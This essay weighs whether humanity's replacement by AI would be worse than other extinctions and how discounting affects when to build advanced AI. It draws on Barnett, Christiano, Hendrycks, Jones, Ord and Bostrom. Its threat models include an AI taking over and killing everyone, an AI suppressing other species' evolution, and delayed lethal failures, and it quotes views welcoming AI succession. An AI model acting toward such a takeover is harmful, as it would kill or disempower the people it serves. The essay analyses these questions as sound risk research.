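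An anti-realist's values may also be broad enough to include the successors'. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, thinks that if people rebuilt civilisation after a collapse, they would recover most of its altruistic potential. He expects a society that keeps reflecting on morality to reach good values, and he is willing to give up judgements peculiar to himself. Christiano was writing about human survivors, but someone with the same attitude could extend it to another species. An anti-realist who wants beings to get what they would want after careful thought would lose less if crows succeeded humans than one who wants the future to contain Bach.

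The loss that Cohen and Frick describe would remain even if our successors shared our values. If two people have identical values and one is drowning, we still have a reason to save that person, even if the other will live.

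## Is replacement by AI different from other ways humans could die out?

If a pathogen killed every human, nothing on Earth would carry on our civilisation, at least until another species evolved. An AI system that killed everyone might still be running afterwards and could use our factories and libraries. Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". He thinks it would be much less bad than an empty planet, though still an absolute disaster for the people who died.

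### Eight billion lives or 10²³

Barnett starts from Bostrom's case for putting safety ahead of speed. That case rests on the number of people who could live if our descendants settled other galaxies, which Barnett puts at far more than 10²³. An asteroid that permanently ended complex life would prevent all those lives.

Barnett adds that AI systems capable of killing everyone would presumably survive, and could build a civilisation that spreads through space in our place. If that civilisation is about as valuable as ours would have been, the loss is eight billion lives rather than 10²³. We can then compare that loss with, for example, the number of lives that faster medical progress might save. Barnett expects any AI powerful enough to exterminate us to be powerful enough to cure ageing too, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should also take the benefits seriously.

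If an asteroid wiped out humanity, evolved successors or aliens might eventually take our place, as AI would if it replaced us. But that would happen much later and with less certainty than replacement by AI.

The AI systems might also fail to survive us. Toby Tremlett, replying to Barnett, points out that someone could use AI to develop a biological weapon that kills everyone before machines can maintain themselves. Dylan Richardson doubts that even very capable systems would build a civilisation. He guesses, without claiming evidence, that there is a 50 per cent chance they would have only brief mental states that end when a task ends. Such a system might kill everyone during a task and then do nothing further.

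Barnett's conclusion holds only if a lasting AI civilisation is almost certain to follow. If there were a 10 per cent chance that nothing lasting followed, the expected loss would be 10²² lives, more than a trillion times the number of people alive today. Only a chance that AI successors would do better than us could offset a loss that large.

AI's dangers and benefits are also less closely linked than Barnett suggests. One reader objects that curing ageing is a narrow goal, while destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale. Guthmann, who also replied to Barnett, mentions nuclear war, which an AI system could help start without being able to cure anything. Guy Raveh suggests speeding up work on specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and slowing down work on large language models.

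Barnett replies that medicine needs much more than research tools. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries that did not exist yet, including large plants for liquefying helium. He expects the greatest medical benefits to come from general-purpose AI agents that can do most human jobs, the same systems that people fear. This is a good reason to think the benefits and dangers will arrive together, but it doesn't make them equally likely.

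### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

A civilisation of machines might invent and build things without anyone experiencing any of it. Bostrom calls this "a Disneyland without children". If value depends on wellbeing, such a future would be worth nothing, and replacement would be as great a loss as the end of all complex life.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett gives several reasons to expect conscious AI. Humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in each lineage, it is probably not a rare accident. Most theories of consciousness also explain it by how a mind processes information, not by what the mind is made of. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state becomes conscious when many parts of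 the mind can use it. Barnett adds that AI systems trained to act in the physical world will face some of the same pressures animals faced.

The octopus example doesn't show whether a computer can be conscious. Octopuses and humans both think with nerve cells, so their separate origins suggest only that consciousness evolves easily in animals with large nervous systems. The argument from theories of consciousness is stronger, but nobody has been able to confirm the theories it depends on.

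Even moderate doubt about whether AI successors would be conscious can imply a large expected loss. If they had a 70 per cent chance of being conscious, and conscious successors were as valuable as us, the expected loss would be 30 per cent of the future's value, or 3 × 10²² lives. But the successors might also be capable of more wellbeing than we are. With the same 70 per cent chance, if conscious successors were worth 1.5 times as much as humans, their expected value would be 105 per cent of ours.

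Richardson thinks it is too simple to ask only whether an AI civilisation would be conscious. It might consist of billions of minds or of one enormous mind. Its experiences might be brief, or mostly painful. We can't use human history to estimate how much good or bad such a civilisation would contain.

On some views, an AI civilisation could have value even if its members weren't conscious. Preference utilitarians think what matters is whether beings get what they want, so they could value such a civilisation as long as its members had real preferences and satisfied them.

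### What the successors would want

Conscious machines could still spend their time producing little of value. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Christiano says that people who feel happy for our AI descendants are imagining something like children. He thinks corporations are an equally good comparison, and imagines an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising a strange equivalent of profit.

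Barnett answers that strange goals are compatible with happy lives. People get satisfaction from owning a luxury watch, and a conscious machine might get as much from making paperclips. He also doubts that the goals would be so strange, because developers train these systems largely on human writing, which is full of human ideas about what is good.

Humans do not spend most of their resources on creating happy lives. Few people are utilitarians, and many of the animals people breed are raised for food. Barnett expects that in a human future, people would mostly buy things for themselves and their families, and conscious AI workers would be a by-product if they were cheaper than unconscious ones. He sees no reason why a by-product of human consumption should be better than a by-product of an AI economy.

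A commenter on the essay disputes the assumption that most value would be a by-product of economic activity. Someone who sets out to create good lives can produce far more of them with the same computers than an economy produces by accident. If people holding even 10 per cent of wealth want to do this, and the rest mostly compete for land on Earth and other status symbols, the first group could buy most of the computing power cheaply.

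A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a computer used on purpose to create good lives produces 1,000 times as much wellbeing as one used for ordinary business, and that humans would devote 10 per cent of their computers to this purpose:

| Share of computers that AI successors devote to creating good lives | Value of their future compared with ours |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
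| 0.1% | 2% |
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 199% |

An economy with only accidental wellbeing would be worth a hundredth of ours, however many conscious workers it had. So it matters much more whether AI systems want to create good lives than whether they happen to enjoy their work. Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2018, arguing that if we aren't happy for an AI to get what it wants, we can't expect its goals to happen to overlap with ours enough to produce much that we value.

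Barnett replies to the commenter that AI systems could turn out to be more utilitarian than humans, since they will learn our moral ideas and humans are not very utilitarian. This is only a possibility, and by the table's figures, being wrong about it could mean losing 99 per cent of the future's value.

Other writers think carefully chosen AI successors would be far better than us. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) compares three futures. In the best, AI systems discover the correct moral values and act on them. In the second, they find a compromise between reasonable moral views. In the third, which he expects if humans stay in charge, no set of values guides the future. He guesses that the second is worth less than a tenth of the best, and the third less than a tenth of the second. If so, the future he expects under human control is worth less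 than 1 per cent of the best one.

But this supports handing power only to the right kind of AI. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence beforehand that the systems are not scheming, that they are good at philosophy and that they will keep revising their values. He also wants them to have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. He is very worried about AI systems without moral aims taking over, and an AI that had killed eight billion people would be very unlikely to have passed his tests. His proposal also lets humans live on and keep the resources near Earth, so they would be replaced only in the sense that they would give up control.

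### A difference of one part in ten trillion

Denkenberger's main objection to Barnett is that the difference between the human and AI futures would be negligible only if their values differed by less than one part in a billion. With Barnett's own figures, the margin is even smaller, because eight billion lives are only 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ of 10²³. If the AI future were worse by one part in ten trillion, the difference would outweigh the deaths of everyone alive today.

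This shows that the stakes are large, but not which future is better. Someone who thinks the AI future is equally likely to be better or worse than the human one, by the same amount, would expect no difference on average. Barnett argues similarly and thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that humans would do better. Vasco Grilo, who also doubts the objection, asks whether dinosaurs would have thought their extinction was bad, even though it helped mammals and eventually humans to evolve.

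Uncertainty is a reason to avoid replacement, however, because people who survive can still choose AI successors later. Christiano makes this point about AI that does what people want, which gives us more time to think before we make any irreversible decision. Suppose an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth twice as much as ours or nothing, so its expected value equals ours. If we could find out first, we would hand over only if it were worth more, and otherwise stay in charge. Counting our civilisation's value as 1, the expected value would then be the average of 2 and 1, which is 1.5, so the chance to decide later is worth half as much as our whole future.

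Humans might never make good use of that chance, because they might refuse to hand over to excellent successors or lose control before they learned enough, as Barnett expects when he says that preventing a takeover only delays it. But even a 1 per cent chance of choosing well would add 0.5 per cent of the future, or 5 × 10²⁰ lives, if the future were otherwise worth the same as before. Someone could object that nobody can estimate these probabilities, but the same objection applies to any confident claim that the two futures are equal.

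Christiano has described an AI that he thinks could be a good successor even though it wasn't built to follow human wishes. Its developers would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show the simulated people the real world and let them take over. He admits the method is implausible. People often confuse whether an AI does what we want with whether we would be glad for it to get what it wants, and the example helps to separate the two. In 2018 he thought the question of which AI systems would be good successors was perhaps the most important in moral philosophy, partly because people need to answer it before they build them.

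### An AI system could stop evolution from starting again

If a pathogen killed all humans, crows or apes might have hundreds of millions of years to evolve into something like us. They would be much less likely to do so if an AI system controlled the planet. Even without being hostile to them, the system could cover the land with solar panels and data centres, much as humans have destroyed the habitats of countless animals by building farms and cities. If it noticed a species learning to smelt metal, it might also prevent that species from becoming a rival.

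Replacement by AI can be worse than other ways of dying out because a permanent AI takeover would prevent another civilisation from evolving. Suppose a pathogen kills all humans, and there is a 50 per cent chance that a civilisation as valuable as ours later evolves. About half of the future's expected value is lost. If an AI system instead takes over permanently and its civilisation is worth 2 per cent of ours, 98 per cent is lost. In this example, replacement is less bad than the pathogen only if the AI civilisation is worth more than half as much as ours. More generally, it has to be worth more than the chance of evolved successors multiplied by their value.

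The AI system would have to last a very long time to stop evolution permanently. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down each year, it would last a million years on average, which is a thousandth of the billion years the Earth may have left. Evolution could then continue if the AI system had left enough animals alive. But an AI civilisation that had spread to other stars would be much harder to end. One that had wiped out complex life on Earth would have done permanent damage even if it broke down the following year.

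Replacement by AI could also have effects beyond the Earth. Guthmann observes that any civilisation that spreads fast from Earth, whether human or AI, could take the place of alien civilisations that have not evolved yet. If the alien civilisations would be good and the AI civilisation would be worthless, it would be better for the universe if the AI system stopped working soon after killing us.

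A planner with a pure time preference of even 0.1 per cent a year would ignore nearly all of this, because that rate gives almost no weight to evolved successors.

### Welcoming the successors

Some people in computing hope that AI will take over from us. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that title. Rich Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable". Asked about AI causing human extinction, he said it would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly considers digital life the natural and desirable next step.

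These quotations appear in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), in which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks attacks the idea of accepting our replacement by AI. He distinguishes two groups who might accept it: accelerationists, who want more intelligence, complexity and energy use in the universe, and utilitarians, who want more wellbeing and don't care which species enjoys it.

The distinction matters because the two groups could disagree about the same AI system. Some accelerationists would consider an unconscious machine civilisation that used the energy of a thousand stars a triumph, while utilitarians would consider it a total loss. Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable doesn't help to decide between them, because people can reasonably want to postpone something inevitable, as most do with their own deaths.

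Hendrycks considers utilitarians the greater danger because their view sounds kind and they have more influence in AI companies. He discusses a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom about digital "super-beneficiaries", which could turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans can. If such beings existed, utilitarianism would favour giving them nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which the super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent.

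Hendrycks calls this a terrarium for humans, but it would be a very large one. If the resources could support 10²³ lives, 0.01 per cent of them could support 10¹⁹, more than a billion times the number of people alive now. His better objection is that nobody can control the future that precisely. He thinks some utilitarians would risk human extinction if people had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and making vast numbers of AI systems happy.

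It is hard to know how many people hold such views. Hendrycks cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 5 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter for survival, and about 10 per cent because they think it will be morally superior. These are Critch's impressions, not survey results. Hendrycks also lists social and professional ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, but he concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

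Hendrycks's moral argument is that a theory which could recommend replacing us must be wrong. Many people will agree, and unacceptable conclusions are evidence against a theory. But slave owners would also have found the conclusions of impartiality unacceptable, so strong feelings in favour of our own group are not always a good guide. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, his view that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This resembles Mogensen's discounting for kinship and has a similar weakness, since someone who talks to an AI assistant all day may be more closely connected to it than to a stranger in another country.

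Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, criticises how people describe replacement. Torres calls the death of our species "terminal extinction" and its death without successors "final extinction". Someone who cares only about final extinction can campaign against "human extinction" and still accept the death of our species if it leaves successors. According to Hendrycks, Bostrom's former institute similarly distinguished between "x-risk" to all intelligence that comes from Earth and "hx-risk" to humans in particular.

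Torres applies the label "pro-extinctionism" to a wide range of people. It fits the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that we should "engineer our extinction" so that artificial beings with better lives can use our resources. It is less fair to others. Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium on AI successors in San Francisco in 2025, wants humanity to give way only to a "worthy successor" with more moral value than all of us together. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligent beings who care about each other and have fun.

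In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres makes the same accusation against Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, whose book calls for an end to the race to build superintelligence. Both would accept strange minds as successors, as long as those minds lived good lives. They campaign against superintelligent AI because they expect that the systems companies are building would create no such minds. Barnett could agree with them that species doesn't matter in itself and still disagree about almost every policy, because he expects much better successors.

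Barnett criticises the view that the human species matters apart from its members and total wellbeing. He calls this "human species preservationism" and rejects it as speciesist. On this view, he says, it would be acceptable to delay a cure for ageing by 100 years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die early. But people can want to keep humanity for the reasons Cohen and Frick give without believing that other minds count for less, just as someone can save a Fra Angelico from a fire without thinking less of other painters.

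AI successors would preserve some things that would be lost if crows succeeded us. They would have our books and could take up unfinished science the day after we died, so Knutzen's relay race might continue without a break. But the AI would have killed us to take over, and many people would not see the continued work as a shared achievement.

### A replacement without a wait

The discount rate has much less effect on replacement than on a restart of evolution, because AI systems could take over within years. The table shows the weight of a year of successors' wellbeing when their civilisation begins:

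| Pure time preference (ρ) | AI civilisation after 10 years | Evolved civilisation after 10 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 10⁻⁴³⁴³ |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10⁻⁴³⁴²⁹ |
| 3% | 0.74 | 10⁻¹³⁰²⁸⁸ |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, an evolved civilisation has practically no weight in the calculation, but an AI civilisation keeps 74 per cent of its weight. A planner who discounts must therefore still ask how good the AI successors would be, because the 74 per cent applies to whatever value their civilisation has, which could be zero.

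A higher discount rate doesn't always count against replacing humanity, and can even favour it if AI systems would build a large civilisation faster than we would. Suppose that either civilisation would start with today's level of wellbeing and reach 100 times that level, AI systems after 100 years and humans after 500. Without discounting, the 400-year delay changes total wellbeing over a billion years by about 0.00004 per cent. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the AI future is worth about 22 times as much as the human one.

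These sums leave out what most people would consider the main point, which is that people would be killed. If AI systems took over at once and were exactly as happy as the people they killed, total wellbeing would not fall. A strict total utilitarian would find no loss except the victims' suffering and any other harm the takeover did. Barnett does count the eight billion deaths as a disaster, because he combines an impersonal view, on which the lost human future is replaceable, with a person-affecting view, on which the particular people who exist now matter.

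The next table separates the two views. It assumes that an AI civilisation begins after 10 years, that evolved successors have a 50 per cent chance of appearing after 10 million years and would be as good as us, and that everyone alive dies in the same way. Each figure is the share of value lost, out of a billion-year future on the impersonal view and out of the remaining lives of existing people on the person-affecting view:

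| What follows | Person-affecting view | Impersonal view, ρ = 0 | Impersonal view, ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complex life | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A possible restart of evolution | 100% | about 50% | 100% |
| AI successors as good as us | 100% | almost nothing | 10% |
| AI successors worth 1% as much | 100% | 99% | 99% |

On the person-affecting view, the happiness of later beings cannot justify the killing to the people who died. But this view gives extinction no extra weight beyond those deaths, so the lives AI might save can outweigh a risk to everyone. In his 2024 essay, Barnett says delaying advanced AI would probably be bad for people alive today unless the chance of extinction, or something similarly bad, is at least one in three. He thinks people alive today would gain a great deal from work to make AI share human preferences, but that this work may be neutral from a total utilitarian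 perspective.

On an impersonal view, almost everything depends on what our AI successors are like, and estimates of their value range from none to far more than ours. Influencing which AI systems we build is therefore much more important than the person-affecting view alone would suggest.

The two views also disagree about a replacement that kills nobody. People might stop having children, live long and comfortable lives with the help of AI, and leave the planet to the machines. This could be better than the present on a strict person-affecting view, but on an impersonal view it could be one of the greatest losses imaginable if the machines felt nothing.

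People might also try to become the successors by copying their minds into computers. Torres doubts that this would work, because a computer could run two copies of the same mind, and one person can't be in France and China at once. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. If he is right and everyone chose to upload, all humans would be dead, even though billions of minds would remember being human.

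## When does the discount rate decide whether, and how fast, to build advanced AI?

Suppose people must choose between building an advanced AI system now and never building one. If the system works, everyone's life is twice as good from then on. If it fails, everyone dies at once. The discount rate makes no difference to whether they should build it, even though the whole future of humanity depends on the choice.

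### Why the rate can cancel out

Ord shows this with his sum for the value of a whole future, which adds up everyone's wellbeing over time after discounting. Call that value V. If AI multiplies wellbeing at every moment by k, it also multiplies V by k. Let s be the chance that humanity survives the building of AI, and count extinction as zero. The expected value of building AI is then s × k × V, which is greater than V if

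s > 1/k

V cancels out, so a higher discount rate shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. The number of future people and the later risk of extinction also cancel out if AI doesn't change them. An AI system that made life 10 per cent better would justify a 9 per cent risk of extinction, and one that made life twice as good would justify a 50 per cent risk. If it made life ten times as good, even a 90 per cent risk would be worth taking, which Ord finds a little disconcerting.

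Ord noticed the result in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a paper by the economist Charles Jones. Jones imagines that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year for as long as society runs it, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides when to switch it off, and consumption then stays at the level it has reached. The discount rate cancels out here as well, so the decision depends on how much people gain from getting richer.

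Jones measures this by comparing the value of a year of life with a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

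How long people should run the AI before stopping depends on the curvature of utility, η. When η is 1 (logarithmic utility), they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and they have taken a one in three chance of extinction. When η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk. When η is 3, the total risk worth taking is 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not switch the system on at any of these values of η. Jones describes both yearly risk figures as "completely made up", so the model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for recommending a particular level of risk.

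Ord's rule helps to explain why η matters so much. With η at 2, wellbeing can't rise above a ceiling, however wealthy people become. On Jones's figures the average American is already at six-sevenths of that ceiling, so k can't exceed 1.17 and the greatest risk worth taking for unlimited wealth is about 14 per cent. Someone who consumes half as much has more wellbeing to gain and could reasonably accept a risk of 29 per cent. With η at 1 there is no ceiling, and unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain death.

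### Benefits that come late or don't last

The discount rate cancels only if AI improves every later moment by the same proportion and any extinction happens immediately. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time and shows the greatest extinction risk worth taking if life would otherwise stay as it is now. The undiscounted figures are for a future of a billion years, except in the row where extinction risk determines its length.

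| What AI does | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles wellbeing at once and for good | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Doubles it for good, but only after 20 years | 50% | 49% | 45% | 35% |
| Doubles it for 100 years only | 0.00001% | 9% | 39% | 49% |
| Leaves wellbeing alone but cuts the later extinction hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% a year | 90% | 45% | 8% | 3% |
| Doubles wellbeing at once, but if it fails, kills everyone after 50 years | 50% | 53% | 82% | Any risk |

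A temporary benefit appeals to people who discount heavily. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a single century of better life justifies nearly the same gamble as a permanent improvement, while a planner who doesn't discount would accept almost no risk for it. A safer future appeals mainly to people who care about the distant centuries it makes more likely. Giving the far future more weight therefore doesn't always make a planner more cautious about AI.

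The bottom row is the most worrying because, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, fifty years of doubled wellbeing are worth more than the entire future they replace. A planner would therefore build the system even if it were certain to kill everyone afterwards. Growiec and Prettner describe several ways in which a disaster could come late. An AI system might have a goal that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, and stop providing it only once technology allows. Or it might run a fast-growing economy whose side effects slowly become lethal.

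The discount rate also fails to cancel out in Jones's second model, where AI poses a single risk of extinction at the start and then raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The greatest risk worth taking is 35 per cent when η is close to 1, 4.9 per cent when it is 2 and 1.9 per cent when it is 3. The discount rate matters because people would eventually have become rich without AI, so AI mainly brings the wealth forward. With η at 2, even if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the acceptable risk would be only 7.1 per cent at Jones's usual discount rate, 2 per cent a year after allowing for births and deaths. With a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, his formula gives an acceptable risk of 0.7 per cent.

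Longer lives change the answer completely. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, the acceptable risk in the model with 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent with η at 2 and 26.5 per cent with η at 3. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra goods do, so they can make up for a much larger chance of dying. Jones then lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points. These are the greatest risks worth taking for infinite consumption:

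| Case | Usual discount rate | Lower discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| η = 2, death rate unchanged | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| η = 2, AI halves the death rate | 30% | 91% |
| η = 3, death rate unchanged | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| η = 3, AI halves the death rate | 27% | 91% |

The 91 per cent figure depends on a questionable assumption about population. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so if fewer people die, the population grows faster for ever, and a patient planner puts great value on the enormous number of people who live later. He also considers a world in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling lifespans there doubles the population only once, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. That is still very high, but it comes from counting the extra people, not from anything special about AI.

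### If a takeover leaves survivors

All these cutoffs treat failure as the death of everyone. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that an AI takeover would kill all humans, and cites arguments by Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, who all write about AI risk. If life after a failure is worth a fraction w of what it would have been without AI, the condition for building AI becomes

s > (1 − w)/(k − w)

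where s is now the chance of avoiding a takeover. If success doubles wellbeing and a takeover halves it, a 67 per cent chance of takeover is worth accepting, instead of 50 per cent. If a takeover makes life as bad as it is now good (w = −1), the limit falls to 33 per cent. The discount rate still cancels as long as w stays the same over time. On an impersonal view, w also includes whatever value AI successors would have.

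The possibility that some people would survive a failure therefore doesn't automatically make the gamble more attractive. But it makes it important to say which kind of failure a probability refers to, because someone who puts the chance of takeover at 30 per cent and the chance of extinction at 10 per cent will get different answers depending on which figure they use.

### How long is it worth waiting?

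The discussion so far has treated AI as a gamble with fixed odds. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, disagrees with this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that the size of the danger depends on how people build the technology. Ord makes a similar point about prices. Someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a shop nearby sells one for a dollar. Similarly, a gamble on AI can be better than never building it and still be a bad choice if a slower approach would bring the same benefits at less risk.

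Slowing down means that the benefits come later, so the discount rate now matters. Suppose a delay of d years would cut the risk of extinction from p₀ to p₁. If we ignore the value of life during the wait, the delay is worthwhile when

e^(−δd) > (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)

The left side is the weight that remains after d years, and the right side is the chance of survival without the delay divided by the chance with it. If the delay cuts the risk from 10 to 9 per cent, the right side is 0.90/0.91, or 0.989. The longest worthwhile delay is then about 4 months at a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year at 1 per cent and 11 years at 0.1 per cent, much the same as in the earlier comparison based on *Astronomical Waste*.

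The rule overstates the loss from delay, because people go on living while they wait. If life after AI would be twice as good as it is now, waiting a year loses them the equivalent of only half a year of the better life. The three limits then rise to 10 months, two and a half years and 25 years.

We can also turn the rule around and ask how much safer a given delay has to make AI. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Starting from a 10 per cent risk, and again ignoring life during the wait, the table shows the cut in risk that would justify each delay, in percentage points:

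| Delay | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 60 days | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 90 days | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 1 year | 0.09 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| 10 years | 0.9 | 9.5 | Impossible |

Whether a 90-day wait would achieve these cuts depends on how fast safety work progresses. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, 90 days would lower a 10 per cent risk by about 0.26 percentage points. That justifies the wait at a discount rate of 1 per cent but not at 3 per cent, so the discount rate decides whether to wait. If safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, 90 days would lower the risk by 1.6 percentage points, which justifies the wait at every rate in the table.

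Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six 90-day waits would total about a year and a half. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the longer delay would have to lower a 10 per cent risk by 4 points to be worthwhile.

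Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The delay rule can account for this, since p₁ should be the risk from whoever builds AI after the delay. If careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, p₁ could be higher than p₀, in which case no discount rate would justify waiting.

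If everyone did wait, the best time to stop waiting would be when another year's safety work no longer made up for another year's discounting. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its remaining size each year. The table again ignores life during the wait:

| Discount rate (δ) | Best wait | Risk when people finally build AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, with a billion years ahead | 160 years | 0.000001% |
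| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% |
| 3% | None | 20% |

People who disagree about these delays may differ only in the discount rate they use. But even a planner who gives full weight to a billion years would wait only 160 years, because by then the risk would be so small that further work could hardly reduce it. This assumes that safety research can keep reducing the risk. If it could not bring the risk below 5 per cent, there would be no point in waiting much longer than it took to reach that level.

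### Waiting while people die

An impersonal planner can treat a 160-year delay as a small part of a very long future, but everyone alive today would be dead by the end of the delay. Bostrom considers the timing from these people's point of view and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure.

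In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, roughly 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

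Discounting matters a lot here because most of those 1,400 years are far in the future. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a pure time preference of 3 per cent lowers the limit from 97 to 44 per cent. Bostrom also allows for an extra year meaning less to someone who already expects a very long life. On its own, with the curvature he takes from studies of health choices, this lowers the limit only to 93 per cent.

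Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make AI safer, although people who die in the meantime miss the benefits. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best wait of 8 months without discounting. The impersonal calculation gave 160 years with the same assumptions. A discount rate of 3 per cent removes the wait altogether in the impersonal calculation, so counting only people alive today shortens the wait almost as much as that rate does.

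Discounting can push Bostrom's answer in either direction. These are the best waits from his formulas, with the risk falling by a tenth each year:

| Life after AI compared with now | 20% risk, ρ = 0 | 20% risk, ρ = 3% | 50% risk, ρ = 0 | 50% risk, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 6 months | None | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
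| Ten times as good | 5 months | None | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

If superintelligence only makes life longer, the benefit is extra years that people would live much later. Discounting makes those years count for less but hardly changes how much the danger of dying now counts, so an impatient person prefers to wait until the launch is safer. If superintelligence also makes life much better, the benefit begins as soon as it works, so an impatient person will accept more danger to avoid delay.

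However wonderful life after advanced AI might be, people should wait if another year's safety work would improve their chance of reaching it by more than they would lose by waiting. In the example above, they should wait until the risk is below 19 per cent without discounting, or below 34 per cent at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait before launch is longer when safety research progresses at a moderate speed than when it is very slow or very fast. With a starting risk of 80 per cent and no discounting, it is best to launch at once if research cuts the remaining risk by only 0.1 per cent a year, because waiting achieves too little. The best wait is 14 years if the remaining risk falls by 10 per cent a year, but less than two years if it falls by 90 per cent, because researchers finish most of the work quickly.

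Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and get its help. In his models, weeks or months of very rapid progress are followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then diminishing returns. He therefore suggests moving quickly until such a system exists and pausing before its full release, usually for months or a few years. A fixed pause makes less sense when safety tests are available, because people can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

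People would want different launch dates. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. Better medicine would favour a later one. If people could expect another 100 years of life without superintelligence instead of 40, his formula would lengthen the 8-month wait to more than 8 years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on slow progress in ordinary medicine, including medicine that uses weaker AI.

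Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might drive development into secret military projects, or leave so much unused computing power that progress is dangerously sudden when the pause ends. A short pause might turn into a permanent ban.

### What existing people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is alarmed that politicians or AI companies might follow Bostrom's calculation. He objects that it considers only people alive today, and mostly their wellbeing, although many of them care about what happens after they die. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand.

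Bostrom allows for people who care about others now alive. A grandmother might accept a delay for the sake of her grandchildren, but a young person might want AI sooner to save a parent. Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. This argument leaves out the wish that humanity should continue, which has no obvious counterpart among the reasons for wanting AI sooner.

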